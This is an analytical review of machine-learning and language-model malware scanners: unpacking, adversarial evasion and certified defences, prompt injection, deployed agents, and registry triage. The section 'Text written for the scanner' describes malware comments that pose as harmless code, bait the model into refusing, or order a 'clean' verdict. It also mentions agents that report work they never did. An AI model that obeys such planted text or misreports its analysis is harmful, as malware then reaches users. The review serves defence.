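The simplest remedy is to unpack a file before a model reads it. Kurlandski and colleagues' experiment shows that this can work almost perfectly when the packer is known and reversible. Custom packers need a generic unpacker, which usually runs the program and tries to capture the restored code from memory. According to Aghakhani and colleagues, such tools assume that the whole program is in memory at some point, that it appears in the last layer of packing, and that the unpacking routine finishes before the program starts. Complex packers violate these assumptions, and some stop working when they detect a debugger.

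A scanner also has to detect whether a file is packed. Signature tools are unreliable for this, and PEiD, a well-known one, misses about 30% of packed files. Entropy is an easy signal to manipulate, and versions of the Zeus malware are designed to keep it low. Aghakhani and colleagues combined several signature tools with two systems that ran the programs, and 5,752 malicious files still appeared unpacked. They inspected 20 of these by hand and found unpacking code in 18.

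Dynamic analysis runs the file, so it does not need readable code. *MLxPack* (Sun, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2022) tested seven machine-learning methods on more than 107,000 packed and unpacked samples, using ten packers. Combining static and dynamic features raised accuracy by about 2% to 3% over either kind alone. This modest gain could matter a lot for a scanner if most of it came from fewer false alarms. Running a file takes time, though, and the delay is less of a problem at a registry than at a download gateway. Malware that detects the sandbox may also get through.

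The last option is to treat an unreadable file as unknown and withhold approval. This is more accurate than calling it malware, because the scanner has no evidence of harm, and it gives the publisher a way to respond. But applying this rule to every packed file would be far too strict. In the earlier example of a million downloads with 100 malicious files, if 75% of the malware and half of the harmless programs were packed, the rule would block 75 malicious files and about 500,000 harmless ones.

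Withholding approval is more practical as a last resort, after the scanner has reversed the common packers and run what it still cannot read, and neither step has explained what the program does. None of these studies measured how many harmless files would remain unexplained at that point. The burden would also depend on where the scanner is used. A package registry could ask the publisher for an unpacked build and distribute that one, which would be little work for most open-source projects. A company that buys commercial software has less influence over its suppliers, and would probably have to approve some packed programs because they carry a valid digital signature from a publisher it trusts.

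## Attacks designed to fool the scanner, and defences

Packing hides a program's code from anyone who tries to read it. An attacker can also leave the code readable and make changes that exploit how a model classifies files. The result is an adversarial example, a malicious file that still works but is labelled benign by the model. Language models may also follow instructions that an attacker has written into the file.

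### Changing the file but not the program

Adversarial examples are best known from image recognition, where an attacker can alter every pixel so slightly that nobody notices. Programs are harder to alter, because changing a single byte can make one crash or behave differently. But people don't look at a program's bytes the way they look at a picture, so the attacker can change many of them as long as the program behaves as before.

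An attacker can change many bytes in a Windows program without changing what the program does. Windows ignores some header fields, sections often end in unused space, and a file can carry extra data that the program never reads. The attacker can also replace some instructions with others that do the same thing.

Kolosnjaji and colleagues found in 2018 that attacks on MalConv, the byte classifier that reads up to two million bytes of a file, needed to add at most 10 kilobytes of data, about 0.5% of what MalConv can read. *Adversarial EXEmples* (2020) confirmed this and explained that the attacks needed that much because the added bytes had to outweigh the suspicious ones in the header.

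Attackers don't need access to the model's internals either. Ling and colleagues (2024), in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, attacked several learned detectors without it and, in most cases, got more than 95% of the altered malware past them. They also tested five commercial antivirus products, which held up better than the research models, though the weakest still missed about 75% of the altered files.

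One early defense was to stop harmless-looking content from counting in a file's favor. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) describes a version of MalConv that uses only signs of malice and classifies a file as benign if it finds none, so adding harmless data should not help malware evade it. But harmless content is also useful evidence. When Saha, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this version in *DRSM*, its accuracy was 88.4%, compared with 98.6% for ordinary MalConv, and some attacks still worked on it.

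### Adversarial training

Another defense is to show the network adversarial examples during training. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (2018) treats this as a problem with two nested steps. Let *S*(*x*) be the set of altered versions of a file *x* that still work, *y* the file's correct label, θ the network's parameters and *L* its error. Training then looks for

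min over θ of the average over all files of [ max over *x*′ in *S*(*x*) of *L*(θ, *x*′, *y*) ]

The inner step finds the version of each file that the network gets most wrong. The outer step adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on those versions.

The inner step is very slow for programs, because software has to analyze the code to check that each altered version still runs. In *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, Lucas, Lin and colleagues measured an average of 908 seconds per file for a method that replaces instructions and 487 seconds for one that moves code around. Adding bytes at the end of a file took about 5 seconds. They estimate that the best network from earlier work needed 174 days of computing.

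GreedyBlock saves time by using training examples that don't run. The network only reads the files, so a broken program can be as useful for training as a working one. GreedyBlock finds the stretches of a file that most influence the network's classification and fills them with misleading values. It alters only one file in each batch, which keeps the training data close to real files. The network also trains with random parts of its input hidden, so that it can't rely on a few bytes.

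Lucas and colleagues attacked each network with seven variants of three kinds of attack. The table gives the success rate of whichever variant worked best:

| Training | Best attack's success | Recall at a 0.1% false positive rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 96% | not given |
| With replaced instructions | 94% | 96% | 341 days |
| With moved code | 71% | 93% | 117 days |
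| With added bytes | 80% | 87% | 6 days |
| With all three | 33% | 91% | 173 days |
| GreedyBlock | 17% | 96% | 11 days |

Training against one kind of attack protected mainly against that kind. Training a network on replaced instructions cut that attack's success rate from 26% to 7%, but added bytes still fooled the network 94% of the time. Training on all three kinds worked much better but lowered recall by 5 points. GreedyBlock lost no recall, and a scanner with its error rates would have a precision of about 91% if 1% of files were malicious.

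The 17% is probably a little optimistic. Lucas and colleagues trained 375 networks with different settings and reported the one that did best against attacks on a fixed set of 100 malicious files, so its result could be partly due to luck with those files. The files were also fairly easy to classify, since at least 40 antivirus engines had flagged each malicious one. The method assumes that another tool has already unpacked the files, and success against three kinds of attack is weak evidence that the network would resist others.

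### A guarantee from randomly reduced copies

Defenses that survive the known attacks often fall to new ones. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) note in *RS-Del* that other researchers broke six of nine defenses accepted by a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, mostly for image classifiers, before the conference began. A certified defense includes a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the scanner's verdict. A proof is needed because testing every change is impossible. Even a 10-kilobyte file has more than 10⁶⁰⁶ versions that differ from it by up to 128 bytes.

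Huang and colleagues' method, called RS-Del, makes 1,000 copies of a file and randomly deletes most of the bytes in each. A version of MalConv trained on files shortened this way then labels every copy, and the original file gets the majority label.

The guarantee depends on how likely the deletions are to remove all of the attacker's changes. Suppose each byte has a 99.5% chance of deletion, and an attacker has replaced 100 bytes. In about 61% of the copies (0.995 to the power of 100), all 100 replaced bytes are deleted, leaving those copies the same as they would have been without the attack. The attack can change the labels of only the other 39%. If every copy of the original file was labeled malicious, at least about 61% still will be, which is a majority.

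To state this in general, let *p* be the chance that a byte is deleted and μ(*x*) the probability that the network labels a random reduced copy of *x* malicious. Let *x*′ be any file that an attacker can make from *x* with at most *r* edits, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one byte. Huang and colleagues prove that

μ(*x*′) ≥ μ(*x*) − 1 + *p*ʳ

A malicious verdict needs a majority, so it cannot change as long as the right-hand side is at least ½. Solving for *r* gives

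*r* ≤ log(3/2 − μ(*x*)) / log *p*

With *p* at 99.5%, a unanimous vote guarantees that the verdict will survive up to 138 edits, and an 80% vote guarantees it for up to 71 edits. The guarantee holds regardless of the attacker's knowledge or computing power. But nobody can calculate μ exactly, so Huang and colleagues estimate it from 4,000 more copies, and each certificate holds with 95% probability.

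The certificate guarantees that small changes to a program won't change the scanner's verdict, but the verdict may still be wrong. If the scanner misses a malicious program, it will also miss the slightly altered versions that the certificate covers.

### The price of the guarantee

Deleting more bytes makes the guarantee larger, but leaves the network less to work with. These are the results on one of the two collections of Windows programs that Huang and colleagues used:

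| Share of bytes deleted | Accuracy | Median number of edits covered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | none |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 |

Surprisingly, a network can classify programs from half a percent of their bytes. Huang and colleagues suggest that it may rely on clues that survive deletion, such as the file's size or how often each byte value occurs. With 1,000 copies, almost every byte also appears in at least one.

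Nearly all of the drop in accuracy from 98.9% to 96.5% comes from missed malware. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, ordinary MalConv missed 1.8% of the malicious files and RS-Del missed 6.8%. On the second collection, deleting 99% of the bytes reduced accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9%.

Attackers rarely want a harmless file to look malicious, so a scanner can give up some protection against that. Huang and colleagues counted a file as malicious if at least 5% of its copies were labeled malicious, and made the network stricter to keep false alarms at 0.5%. These changes hardly affected recall, but they raised the median guarantee for malicious files from 137 edits to 578 and lowered the one for benign files to 10.

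A verdict on a one-megabyte file took about 9 seconds. Deleting the bytes took nearly all of that time, and a better program could do it faster.

### A guarantee from separate pieces

Saha and colleagues' method, DRSM, uses no randomness. It cuts the file into windows of equal length, has MalConv label each one, and again takes the majority. If an attacker changes one continuous block of *b* bytes and the windows are *w* bytes long, the block can touch at most

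Δ = ⌈*b*/*w*⌉ + 1

windows, where the brackets mean rounding up. Each vote that switches from malicious to benign shrinks the lead by two. With *n*ₘ malicious and *n*ᵦ benign votes, and ties counting as malicious, the verdict is therefore safe if

*n*ₘ ≥ *n*ᵦ + 2Δ

Suppose a scanner splits a two-megabyte file into eight windows of 256 kilobytes, and the vote among them is six to two. An attacker's 255-kilobyte block can overlap at most two windows, so the result is safe because the attacker can at worst force a tie.

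That is far more bytes than RS-Del covers, but the guarantee applies to fewer files. With eight windows, DRSM's accuracy was 97.8%, and 41% of test files got a correct verdict guaranteed against a block of this size. With 24 windows, 54% got a guarantee, but against a block only a third as large, and accuracy fell to 90.2%. A small window often contains nothing that marks the program as malware.

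Small files are probably one reason so many had no guarantee. Windows that contain only filler after the end of the file don't vote, so a program shorter than 768 kilobytes has at most three votes in the eight-window version and cannot reach the necessary lead of four.

The guarantee also assumes that the changes are all in one place. One altered byte in each window could in theory flip every vote. Saha and colleagues consider an attack on every window difficult but feasible, and they did not test one.

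### How many bytes attackers change

Huang and colleagues measured how much several published attacks change a file, and how often each one fooled MalConv with and without RS-Del. The two success rates in each cell come from their two collections:

| What the attack changes | Median edits | Success against MalConv | Success against RS-Del |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor header fields | 17 | 0.6%, 1% | 0%, 0% |
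| An obsolete part of the header | 58 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| The position of code | 17,200 | 74%, 94% | 57%, 75% |
| Unused space | 34,700 | 58%, 96% | 85%, 44% |
| Adds content from benign programs | 2,100,000 | 99%, 76% | 54%, 100% |

The guarantee covers up to 137 edits, which is enough for the two header attacks, but those hardly ever worked anyway. The smallest effective attack makes about 125 times that many edits, and the largest about 15,000 times as many. Packing a program changes almost the whole file, so it is also far outside the guarantee.

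RS-Del often helped beyond its guarantee, but not reliably, and it made two of the results in the table worse. Adding content from benign programs fooled it every time on the second collection. That would make sense if the network relies on byte frequencies, since two megabytes of ordinary software would change those completely. These tests used a deletion rate of 97%, so stronger settings might give different results.

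DRSM did better in its developers' tests. Bytes added at the end of a file fooled ordinary MalConv 82.5% of the time, but the eight-window version of DRSM only 7%. Moved code fooled MalConv 89.5% of the time and the various versions of DRSM between 1% and 42%. Content from benign programs fooled MalConv 24% of the time, far less often than in Huang and colleagues' tests, and DRSM at most 4%. The success rate of the same kind of attack can evidently vary a lot with the data and settings, so the two defenses' results are not directly comparable.

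Even a guarantee of 137 bytes compares well with ordinary signatures. Huang and colleagues ran a set of commercial detection rules on a sample of files and found that 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes, which an attacker can change to escape the rule.

### Later certified methods

*Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) also classifies a file by a vote among its pieces, and extends the guarantee from overwritten blocks to inserted ones. Inserted data is harder to handle because it shifts everything after it.

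Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, apply voting to a classifier that uses features chosen by experts. They sort 2,381 features into groups of about 50, then make 50 versions of each file's feature list, each with a random fifth of the groups set to zero and some noise added. The classifier labels each version, and the file gets the majority label. The method works with any classifier, including the decision trees that have done well in other tests.

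The resulting guarantee covers small changes in a program's features, but it can't be converted into a limit on the number of bytes an attacker changes, because adding one section to the program can alter its size, entropy, byte counts and section table all at once.

The training data could also cause false alarms. Giri and colleagues made reduced versions of files that looked malicious, but not of benign ones. A classifier trained this way could learn that missing features are a sign of malware and then flag benign files, because all 50 versions used to scan a file have features missing.

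### Text written for the scanner

None of these attacks and defences involved a large language model. Attackers have found a simpler way to fool those, called prompt injection. They place text in the suspicious file that the model may mistake for part of its task, because it receives the task and the file as one sequence of tokens.

Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, traces the technique in real malware for Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group. The first known case, FRUITSHELL, is a script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. A comment at the top, addressed to AI tools, describes the script as a harmless prime number generator, although it contains no code for generating primes. The comment has no effect when the script runs. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine unrelated scripts from at least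 four attackers.

The security company ESET found a script with a comment meant to prevent a verdict rather than change it, as FRUITSHELL's comment is meant to do. According to ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026), a Russia-aligned group used the script in an attack on a target in Ukraine, where it was meant to download and install further malware. The comment asks for help with building a nuclear weapon. Language models normally refuse such requests, and the attacker apparently hoped that the model would stop before it reached the malicious code.

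ESET also describes malicious Python packages that placed false instructions and forbidden requests ahead of the harmful code. One text told the model to report the package as clean. In another case, an npm package repeated a short phrase tens of thousands of times before its malicious script, presumably to fill up the model's input.

### How common it is, and whether it works

Such malware still seems rare. Talos confirmed 84 samples in four families between January 2025 and July 2026, or four to five a month, while GitHub finds hundreds of malicious packages a day. The true number is certainly higher, because Talos can count only the samples it finds, but most malware authors evidently don't try to fool scanners this way.

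In Talos's tests, the most effective versions of the technique moved the result in the attacker's favor in about 35% of runs. Finding the text in real malware shows what an attacker intended, but neither Talos's samples nor ESET's script proves that it caused a scanner in use to miss malware.

A success rate of 35% would still be a serious problem for a scanner that relied on a language model alone. If the model normally caught 95% of malware and every attacker used the technique, its recall would fall to about 62%. Attackers can also try several differently worded versions. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one of three would succeed is about 73%.

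### When the model refuses

An attack can make the model refuse to give a verdict instead of giving a wrong one. The effect of a refusal depends on the software around the model. If that software blocks only files that the model calls malicious, a refusal lets the malware through. If it approves only files that the model calls clean, the attacker gains at most a delay. The same applies to a file that is too long for the model to finish. Zeltser's *AI-Assisted Malware Analysis Tips* (2026) warns of a similar problem with agents, which may report that a tool found nothing when it failed or ran out of time.

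A model's refusal to analyze a package is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove malice. With its public safeguards on, GPT-6 Astra refused to analyze many of the SRE-Bench programs, though none were written to provoke a refusal. Legitimate security tools could easily trigger refusals too. A registry that blocked every refused package would drive such tools away, so it makes more sense to hold the package and examine it by other means.

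The cause of the refusal is more informative. A security tool contains code that looks dangerous, but there is no reason for an installation script to mention nuclear weapons. To find the cause, a scanner could remove the comments and run the model again. If the model then gives a verdict, the comments caused the refusal, and someone should find out why they are there.

### Keeping the file's text from acting as instructions

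Fetterman recommends that scanners always treat text inside a sample as evidence, never as an instruction. This is hard to achieve because, as ESET points out, current language models can't reliably separate the two. Marking where the file begins and ends may help, but the model can still ignore the marks.

Ordinary software can enforce some of the separation by removing comments from source code before the model sees it, although names and text that the program uses have to stay. Compiling a program already removes its comments, so attackers have fewer places to put text in a binary. The scanner can also search for text that addresses an AI system and count it against the file. Fetterman argues that this will always be possible because the text has to be readable. An agent that decrypts hidden data could come across such text only after decryption, so the search should cover everything the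 model reads, not just the original file. It should also allow for legitimate projects, some of which now include instructions for AI coding assistants.

An agent needs stricter limits than a model that only returns a verdict, because injected text could make it misuse its tools. Zeltser advises running the agent in an isolated lab, allowing only the network connections it needs, and requiring a person's approval before it uploads files, installs tools or runs the sample.

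### A second scanner that cannot follow instructions

Prompt injection doesn't work on a byte classifier or a set of detection rules, because neither follows instructions written in a file's comments. Suppose a second scanner of this kind catches 90% of malware, and prompt injection has reduced the language model's recall to 62%. If a file must pass both scanners and their errors are independent, together they still catch about 96%. They also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 1% of harmless files, together they flag about 2%.

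The opposite rule, which blocks a file only if both scanners flag it, greatly reduced false alarms on npm packages. But under that rule, an attacker who fools the language model gets the malware through even if the other scanner flags it. In the example, the pair would catch only about 56% of the malware.

A registry could let the language model overrule the simpler scanner except when the model refuses, fails to finish or reads text addressed to an AI system. If the scanners disagree in those cases, the registry could run the file in a sandbox, where comments and unused bytes have no effect on what the program does. Huang and colleagues warn that attackers can also mislead models that judge recorded behavior, by making a program call extra functions, but this at least requires attackers to change what the program does.

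## Evidence from scanners in use

Scanners in use receive whatever files people upload or install, rather than files a researcher picked for a test. The companies that run these scanners have published some results, mostly their own measurements on files that were new or already hard to judge, and outsiders have measured much less.

### How Project Ire reaches a verdict

Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* (August 2025) describes Project Ire, a prototype agent that analyzes a file without information about its origin or purpose. Automated tools first identify the file's type and structure and mark areas that need attention. Two analysis frameworks, angr and Ghidra, then reconstruct the control flow graph, a map of the order in which the program's parts can run. A language model works through the program function by function, using decompilers, sandboxes and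 other tools, and summarizes what the important functions do.

The agent records each result in a log that Microsoft calls the chain of evidence. In one test on a rootkit, malware that hides deep inside the operating system, it found a function that redirects another program's starting point to different code. It also found functions that send requests to device drivers, but reported that it could not tell whether those were malicious.

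The agent can check its report with a validator, a tool that compares the report's claims with the chain of evidence and draws on statements from Microsoft's reverse engineers. When analyzing a program that shuts down antivirus software, the agent correctly found the code that ends antivirus processes but mistook another function for a defense against debuggers. The validator marked the claim about debuggers as unsupported. The verdict was still right, because the first function was enough evidence.

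This kind of check should help with the problem Quarkslab had, where agents described work they had never done, but it can't show that the verdict is correct. Microsoft acknowledges that there is no automatic test of whether a malware classification is right, because many behaviors, such as resisting analysis, occur in both malicious and legitimate software.

### Project Ire's two tests

Microsoft first tested the agent on Windows drivers, the programs that let the operating system control hardware. The malicious ones came from Living off the Land Drivers, a public database of drivers that attackers use, and the benign ones from Windows Update. The agent classified 90% of the files correctly, with a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.83, and wrongly flagged 2% of the benign drivers.

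These drivers were public, so the language models' training data may have included information about some of them. The second test avoided that problem by using nearly 4,000 files created after the training data ended. Microsoft's other automated tools could not classify these files, which were waiting for an expert. On these files, the precision was 0.89, the recall 0.26 and the false positive rate 4%.

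A precision of 0.89 sounds almost as good as the first result, but it depends on how many of the files were malicious. Microsoft does not give that share, but it follows from the other figures. If *P* is the precision, rearranging the earlier precision formula gives

*b* / (1 − *b*) = *PF* / ((1 − *P*)*R*) = (0.89 × 0.04) / (0.11 × 0.26) ≈ 1.24

which makes *b* about 55%. Because Microsoft rounded its figures, the true share could be anywhere from about 50% to 60%.

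With fewer malicious files, the same error rates would give a much lower precision:

| Malicious share of files | Precision at the driver test's rates | Precision at the second test's rates |
|---|---|---|
| About half, as tested | 98% | 89% |
| 1% | 30% | 6% |
| 0.01% | 0.4% | 0.06% |

The last column is probably too pessimistic for ordinary downloads, since most of them are easier to classify than files that every other tool had failed to classify. But even at the driver test's rates, most alarms would be false if 1% of files were malicious.

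The second test also shows that a "benign" verdict can be weak evidence that a file is safe. Out of 4,000 files like those in the test, about 2,200 would be malicious. The agent would catch roughly 570 of those and miss more than 1,600, while wrongly flagging about 70 harmless files. Nearly half of the files it did not flag would therefore be malware. Its alarms could save analysts time, but analysts would still have to examine every file it did not flag.

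### Project Ire in 2026

In 2025 Microsoft announced that its Defender organization would use the prototype agent Project Ire under the name Binary Analyzer. Microsoft's *Project Ire* page still describes this as a future step, stating that it "will ship as Binary Analyzer". Defender has blocked at least one piece of malware based on the agent's report, but Microsoft's posts do not show that the agent routinely classifies customers' files.

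In *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen* (June 2026), Microsoft reports that its researchers searched VirusTotal for relatives of LOTUSLITE, a Windows backdoor that the security company Acronis had described. They found a variant that only one of 72 antivirus engines flagged on May 28. The Ire agent classified it as malicious in a single run without any hints, and described how the program installs itself and communicates with its operator. A week later, seven of 70 engines, including Microsoft's own, flagged the file.

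The file contained misleading text. One function was named as if it dealt with a network driver, but its code only made the malware start whenever the user logged in. The agent noted the suspicious name without claiming that the program intercepted network traffic. The file also included the phrase "BelievemeIamMustang-Panda", which refers to the hacking group Mustang Panda. The agent did not attribute the malware to anyone. Microsoft points out that such text could bias a language model's verdict.

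This is a good result on a file that most scanners missed. But Microsoft picked the file because it resembled known malware, and one correct detection doesn't show how often the agent raises false alarms. Similarly, Mike Walker, a research manager at Microsoft, said in Help Net Security's *Project Ire* that the agent had contradicted a human expert in several cases and turned out to be right, but he gave no count of the cases in which the expert was right.

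### Code Insight on a day's worth of Apple programs

VirusTotal has used language models on incoming files since 2023. Its scanner, Code Insight, began with small PowerShell scripts and now summarizes many kinds of files. Users see the summaries alongside the antivirus results. VirusTotal receives more than two million files a day. In an older test by Google Cloud on 1,000 Windows files, Gemini 1.5 Flash took an average of 12.72 seconds per file, not counting unpacking and decompilation. At that speed, keeping up with two million files a day would require running about 290 requests at once.

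*Reversing at Scale* (Quintero, Bennett and Tarter, 2025) describes a cheaper method than an agent for scanning compiled Apple programs. Software extracts the program's entry points, its important imports and exports, relevant text and summaries of selected functions. Gemini receives only this extract and answers once. The cost stays manageable however large the program is, but any harmful code left out of the extract never reaches the model.

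On October 18, 2025, Code Insight analyzed all 9,981 Apple programs that VirusTotal received for the first time that day, using only the files and no antivirus results. It classified 164 of them as malicious. Sixty-seven were flagged by at least one of VirusTotal's antivirus engines.

The team then reviewed files on which the two disagreed. Microsoft's engine wrongly flagged 30 harmless files, and ClamAV, an open-source scanner, flagged three that broke its policy on cracked software but were not inherently malicious. Code Insight cleared all 33. Almost half of the files flagged by at least one engine were false alarms or borderline cases. This supports researchers' practice of labeling a file as malware only when several engines flag it.

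Quintero and colleagues also say that Code Insight found "nearly 100" files that the engines had missed, but the number should be at least 130. Code Insight flagged 164 files and the engines flagged 67. Code Insight cleared 33 of those 67, so both flagged at most 34. The figure of nearly 100 matches 164 minus 67, which would be the right calculation only if Code Insight had flagged every file the engines did.

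Some of these files were clearly malware. One Mac program downloaded a script, ran it and sent the user's data to a server. No antivirus engine flagged it on the first day. Three flagged it nine days later, and eleven did by October 28. Another file, for modified iPhones, promised free premium features in Adobe Lightroom but showed a fake login window to steal passwords. It still had no antivirus detections more than two weeks later.

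Other files were less clearly malware. Many were adware, game cheats or tools for generating license keys, and at least one, a component of the legitimate reverse-engineering tool Hopper, was a false alarm. Code Insight described the component accurately but wrongly reported its normal communication with other software as a connection to an attacker. Quintero and colleagues don't say how many of the 130 or more files were malware, so Code Insight's precision is unknown. Its recall is also unknown, because they don't describe any review of the roughly 9,800 files that neither Code Insight nor the engines flagged.

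Files on VirusTotal also differ from ordinary downloads, because people often upload a file when they already suspect it or want to test a scanner. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (McBroom, 2026) gives an extreme example from the security company Palo Alto Networks. Only 12 of 405 malware samples that used AI in some way had appeared on computers protected by the company's main endpoint product.

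### When a scanner flags harmless software

A major antivirus product wrongly labeled the 30 legitimate Apple programs as malware. Microsoft confirmed the mistake and corrected its signatures on October 31, 13 days after the test. Quintero and colleagues do not report whether the alarms stopped anyone from installing or running the programs.

They describe how a single false alert can occupy a security team for hours before somebody clears it. The software's developer depends on the antivirus company to correct the signature, and the company first has to learn of the mistake. In this case a language model helped find the false alarms, which suggests that such models could be used to review what other scanners have flagged, even if they don't catch more malware themselves. A person would still need to check the files they propose to release.

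### Skills and extensions for AI agents

VirusTotal has since extended Code Insight to add-ons for AI agents. OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers, can learn new tasks from "skills", small packages with written instructions and sometimes code. A February post on VirusTotal's blog (on the same page as *Crowdsourced AI += Knostic*, 2026) reports that Code Insight had analyzed more than 3,016 skills and found malicious characteristics in hundreds. One publisher accounted for 314 malicious skills.

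One skill, called "Yahoo Finance", contained almost no code, and no antivirus engine flagged it. Its instructions told users to download and run a program from an untrusted source before using it. A byte classifier trained on compiled programs can't interpret such instructions, but a language model can read them. However, VirusTotal's count does not show how many harmless skills Code Insight flagged. VirusTotal says some skills looked dangerous only because their authors had written insecure code. CHASE failed to distinguish insecure code from malicious code in one of its two false alarms on Python packages.

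An experimental VirusTotal plugin for another agent, Hermes, passes on Code Insight's summaries as advice. Even with strict blocking turned on, it blocks only exact copies of files that VirusTotal has already flagged. If VirusTotal is unreachable, the plugin lets the agent continue by default. These choices avoid interrupting legitimate work, but they can let new malware through.

### What other vendors have disclosed

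CrowdStrike has published less about its byte models in use. Its Binary Transformer clearly outperformed a classifier made of decision trees in a test on shellcode, short pieces of machine code that attackers typically inject into a running program. Shellcode is much smaller than a complete application, so the result may not hold for downloads. The model also needed several tens of megabytes of memory, compared with less than ten for the decision trees, and CrowdStrike was still trying to shrink it for the software on customers' machines. Only a limited number of analysts have received the Large Byte Model, and the scores described earlier were measured in the laboratory.

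Google offers customers of its threat intelligence service an agent that can reverse engineer a whole program. According to Google Cloud, the agent's reports cite the decompiled code, so an analyst can check them. These citations make individual mistakes easier to find, but a buyer can't learn from them how common mistakes are.

The gap between SocketAI's results in its developers' test and the rebuilt version's results shows why outside tests matter. But without access to Socket's own service, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the gap comes from the rebuilding.

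### What PyPI's administrators would accept

The most direct evidence on how many false alarms are tolerable comes from PyPI, which introduced experimental malware checks in 2020 and later stopped using them. In *Bad Snakes*, Vu, Newman and Meyers (2023) interviewed people who ran the registry or had worked on the checks. They then tested the checks and two other tools, Bandit4Mal and OSSGadget, on a benchmark.

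The administrators considered even a false positive rate of 0.01% too high, and the tools' rates were between 15% and 97%. Stricter thresholds reduced false alarms, but the tools then caught too little malware to be useful. Some checks raised alarms more often on benign packages than on malicious ones.

PyPI's size explains much of this. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook reports that publishers uploaded 3.9 million files in 2025, or about 10,700 a day. If a scanner judged each file separately, a false positive rate of 15% would produce about 1,600 false alarms a day, and a rate of 0.01% about one. Even one a day may be hard to manage, because PyPI has only one full-time employee for safety, helped by a few volunteer administrators. Chainguard, a software security company, concludes in its summary of the study that false positives matter more to a registry than missed malware does.

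By this standard, even the best recent results on Python packages fall short. CHASE wrongly flagged 0.08% of harmless packages. In its five-week trial, MalGuard wrongly flagged about 0.05% of the packages, five times the rate that the administrators rejected. But the trial produced only about four alarms a day, roughly three of them correct, which is fewer than the five or six malware reports that PyPI handled on an average day in 2025. A scanner of this quality might therefore be acceptable if somebody else checked its alarms first.

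### Outside reporters at PyPI

Vu and colleagues found that security researchers outside PyPI were already scanning its packages with their own tools and reporting what they found. The researchers, who have more time and better tools than the registry's administrators, therefore deal with most of the false alarms, and the administrators mainly see cases that still look suspicious after a first check.

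PyPI has since made this system faster. Reporters used to send emails, but in March 2024 PyPI added a button for reporting malware to each project's page (*Malware Reporting Evolved*, 2024). It now also gives more weight to reports from trusted reporters, and automatically quarantines a project when the reports against it carry enough weight. In 2025 PyPI processed more than 2,000 malware reports, and it says it handled 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day (PyPI, 2025).

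Those times are short for a registry with so few staff, but long for a popular package. When attackers added malware to the package telnyx in 2026, the first report arrived after 1 hour and 45 minutes, according to PyPI (2026). The automatic quarantine followed 1 hour and 57 minutes later, so more than half of the exposure came after somebody had reported the malware.

The poisoned version of litellm was available for 2 hours and 32 minutes. Larson (2026), in *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)*, counts 119,000 compromised downloads in that time, about three times the earlier estimate (nearly 800 downloads a minute). Between 40% and 50% of litellm installations were set to fetch the newest version automatically, so they received the malware as soon as it appeared. A 24-hour wait before the package manager installs new releases, like pnpm's, would have outlasted both attacks.

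npm's scan before publication could prevent such exposure altogether. npm can do this partly because GitHub, a much larger organization than PyPI, has people to review the packages that its scanner holds back.

### A staged scanner for a million files

An organization can apply the same idea on its own by running the fastest check on every file first. Suppose 100 of a million downloaded programs are malicious. A fast classifier screens all of them, an agent examines those the classifier flags, and people judge those the agent also flags.

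Let the classifier catch 95% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%, close to the results of EMBER2024's decision trees on their ordinary test set. It flags 95 malicious files and 9,999 harmless ones. For the agent, Project Ire's two tests suggest a better and a worse case:

| Files | At the driver test's rates | At the second test's rates |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, passed on to people | 79 | 25 |
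| Harmless, passed on to people | 200 | 400 |
| Malicious, cleared by the agent | 16 | 70 |
| Malicious, missed by the classifier | 5 | 5 |

Such a scanner would probably perform between these two results. The agent would receive files that one classifier found suspicious, which should be harder than public drivers but easier than files that all of Microsoft's other tools had failed on.

Microsoft has not included costs in its descriptions of Project Ire. A rough estimate can use the $1.00 and 16 minutes that Gemini 3.1 Pro needed on average to examine a clean server program in Quesma's tests. Assume also that a person needs an hour per file and costs $100 an hour. At the driver test's rates, the costs are:

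| Stage | Files examined | Working time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 1,000,000 | 2 to 4 hours | a few dollars |
| Agent | 10,094 | about 2,700 hours | $10,100 |
| People | 279 | 279 hours | $27,900 |

The total is about $38,000, or less than four cents per download. If the people make no mistakes, the scanner blocks 79 malicious files at about $480 each. About 112 copies of the agent working in parallel could finish in a day.

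Leaving out either automated stage would cost far more. Without the agent, people would have to judge all 10,094 flagged files at a cost of about $1 million, though they would also catch the 16 malicious files that the agent wrongly cleared. Without the classifier, the agent would examine a million files at a similar cost and send people nearly 20,000 false alarms.

The cost of the agent stage depends heavily on the model. At Claude Opus 4.6's $5.69 per clean program, the stage would cost about $57,000. *MalTotal* (2026), which tested a system for detecting malicious code in several programming languages, found that no model was best in all of them. It recommends DeepSeek-V3 for large-scale scanning because models like GPT-4o cost much more and gave only slightly better results in some cases.

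### Malware that never reaches the second stage

The five malicious files that the classifier missed never reach the agent or a person. A better agent would not help with them. If *R*₁, *R*₂ and *R*₃ are the shares of malware that each stage catches among the malicious files it receives, the recall of the whole scanner is

*R* = *R*₁ × *R*₂ × *R*₃

With perfect people, this is 0.95 × 0.83 × 1, or about 79%. Even a perfect agent could raise it only to 95%.

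The later stages also wouldn't reveal that the classifier had become worse. Suppose a new kind of malware appears and the classifier's recall falls to 50%. The agent then receives 10,049 files instead of 10,094, a drop of less than half a percent. Ordinary daily variation would hide this drop, although 50 malicious files would now get through unexamined.

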